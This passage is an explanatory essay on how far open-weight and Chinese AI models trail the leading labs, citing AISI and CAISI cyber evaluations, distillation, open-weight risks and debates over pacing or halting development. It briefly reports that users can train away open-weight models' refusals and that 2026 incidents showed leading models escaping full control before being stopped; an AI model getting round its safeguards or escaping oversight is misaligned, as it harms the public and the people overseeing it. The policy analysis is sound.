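| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking, long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |

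DeepSeek's own figure is the least reliable because a developer can choose tests that suit its model. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the gap in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This is probably the best single estimate, because AISI has less stake than CAISI or DeepSeek in the success of the US or China, but it covers only hacking.

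Later reports disagree about the trend. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. Both claims can be true, because a percentage gap depends on the difficulty of the test. V4 Pro is 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one school mathematics contest, where both score above 95%, but 34 points behind on PortBench.

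A model that trails the leaders by only a few months can also be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested Moonshot AI's new model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so. But on average it reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also never gained full control of a target in 41 attack-building tasks, whereas the leading models did so in about 20.

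All of these estimates are measured from public release, so they exclude any stronger models that the leaders use privately. They also don't show whether followers will match the sudden improvements of 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller ones. AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stayed between four and nine months, an open-weight model would match it by about the middle of 2027.

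The slow developer in the worked example at the start was harmless for ten years, but an AI developer's lag behind the leaders provides only a few months. AISI describes those months as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If outside safeguards halved the danger every five years, as in one version of the example, a six-month delay would reduce it by only 7%. If defenders used the leaders' models to repair software fast enough to halve the danger every six months, the same delay would reduce it by half.

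### How followers keep up

Some of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' work. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the research. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The report comes from Republican committee chairmen who want to restrict Chinese AI.

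If the chairmen are right, the followers are less skilled than their present position suggests, and they would fall further behind if the leaders could stop the copying. The chairmen also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, so blocking access to the leaders' models would not cut off all outside help.

Published weights spread capability further, to people who could not train an advanced model themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leaders' models. Using a model requires far less skill than building one. The Khan network's customers needed engineers to run their centrifuges, but someone who downloads a model needs only suitable computers and ordinary technical knowledge. AISI estimates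 that a long simulated attack costs about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Other developers can match the leaders' capabilities without adopting many of their precautions. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, and that users can often train away a model's refusals. Even a skilled and careful developer would have these problems if it published its weights.

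Open weights also have benefits, since people can study the models, run them without sending private data to a company, and use them for defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by AI agents, according to a headline listed by Constellation Research.

These facts make it unsafe to rely on a developer's incompetence for protection. A group that lacks the skill to build an advanced model may still be able to download one within a year of the leaders' release. It is uncertain whether such a group could do as much damage by accident as on purpose. Most of the measured danger from open-weight models is misuse, such as hacking. Loss of control is more likely to begin with a developer training the most capable models.

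### What to do about the leaders and their rivals

People who accept much of this evidence draw opposing conclusions from it. Some conclude that governments should help the most careful leaders stay ahead, because a company with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work. In Gan's model of the race, a lab that halves the share of computing power it devotes to capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the most dangerous period. A lead of four to eight months would just about cover that delay. The House committee chairmen favor measures that would lengthen the American lead, including penalties for distillation, though they are more concerned about security and dependence on China than about careful development.

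This plan is weak because the leading American companies also compete with each other. On CAISI's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level, each ahead on some tasks, so neither could slow down for months without falling behind the other. The companies have also been weakening their promises to pause, so even one with a clear lead might not use it to be more careful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers "pace the frontier" by slowing capability research so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the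 profits of the companies already in front. They have a point about motives, since a limit that also applied to followers would make it harder for them to catch up. But the proposal could still reduce the danger even if it serves the leading companies' interests.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race. In his illustrative model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on research would cut it much further. The Future of Life Institute notes that the pauses proposed earlier would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including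 the United States and China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

Another view is that people concerned about safety should avoid creating close rivals. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post from OpenAI's early years, argues that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have taken time to check its work before doing anything dangerous. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to make AI safer, but it became a credible competitor, which gave both organizations a reason to rush. Publishing its research also helped others who might care less about safety. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became another close rival.

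The history fits this argument but doesn't prove that a single leader would have been more careful. Both newer companies now have higher safety scores than Google DeepMind, though OpenAI's letter grade is the same. That comparison doesn't prove the opposite, because no one knows how DeepMind would have behaved without them. The advice is of limited use now that several close rivals exist, but it still applies to new ones. For example, it counts against the House chairmen's proposal to build up American open-weight models if those models would help more developers get close to the leaders.

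Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt all developers, careful or not. They don't believe any team using today's methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Even if doing so safely were possible, they expect the companies would fail, given the competence and seriousness those companies have shown so far. If they are right, the differences in safety grades hardly matter, and the most skilled developer is the most dangerous because it will build a superintelligence first.

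The incidents of 2026 support part of this case, since the leading companies clearly don't have full control of their models. But people detected and stopped those models, so the incidents can't show that a more advanced system would be impossible to control. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepts that estimate could still want a halt because the stakes are so high, but would have reason to ask how far better methods and more time could lower the risk.

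A halt would also have to cover every capable developer. If it covered only the current leaders, companies a few months behind could overtake them, and several of those have the worst safety grades.
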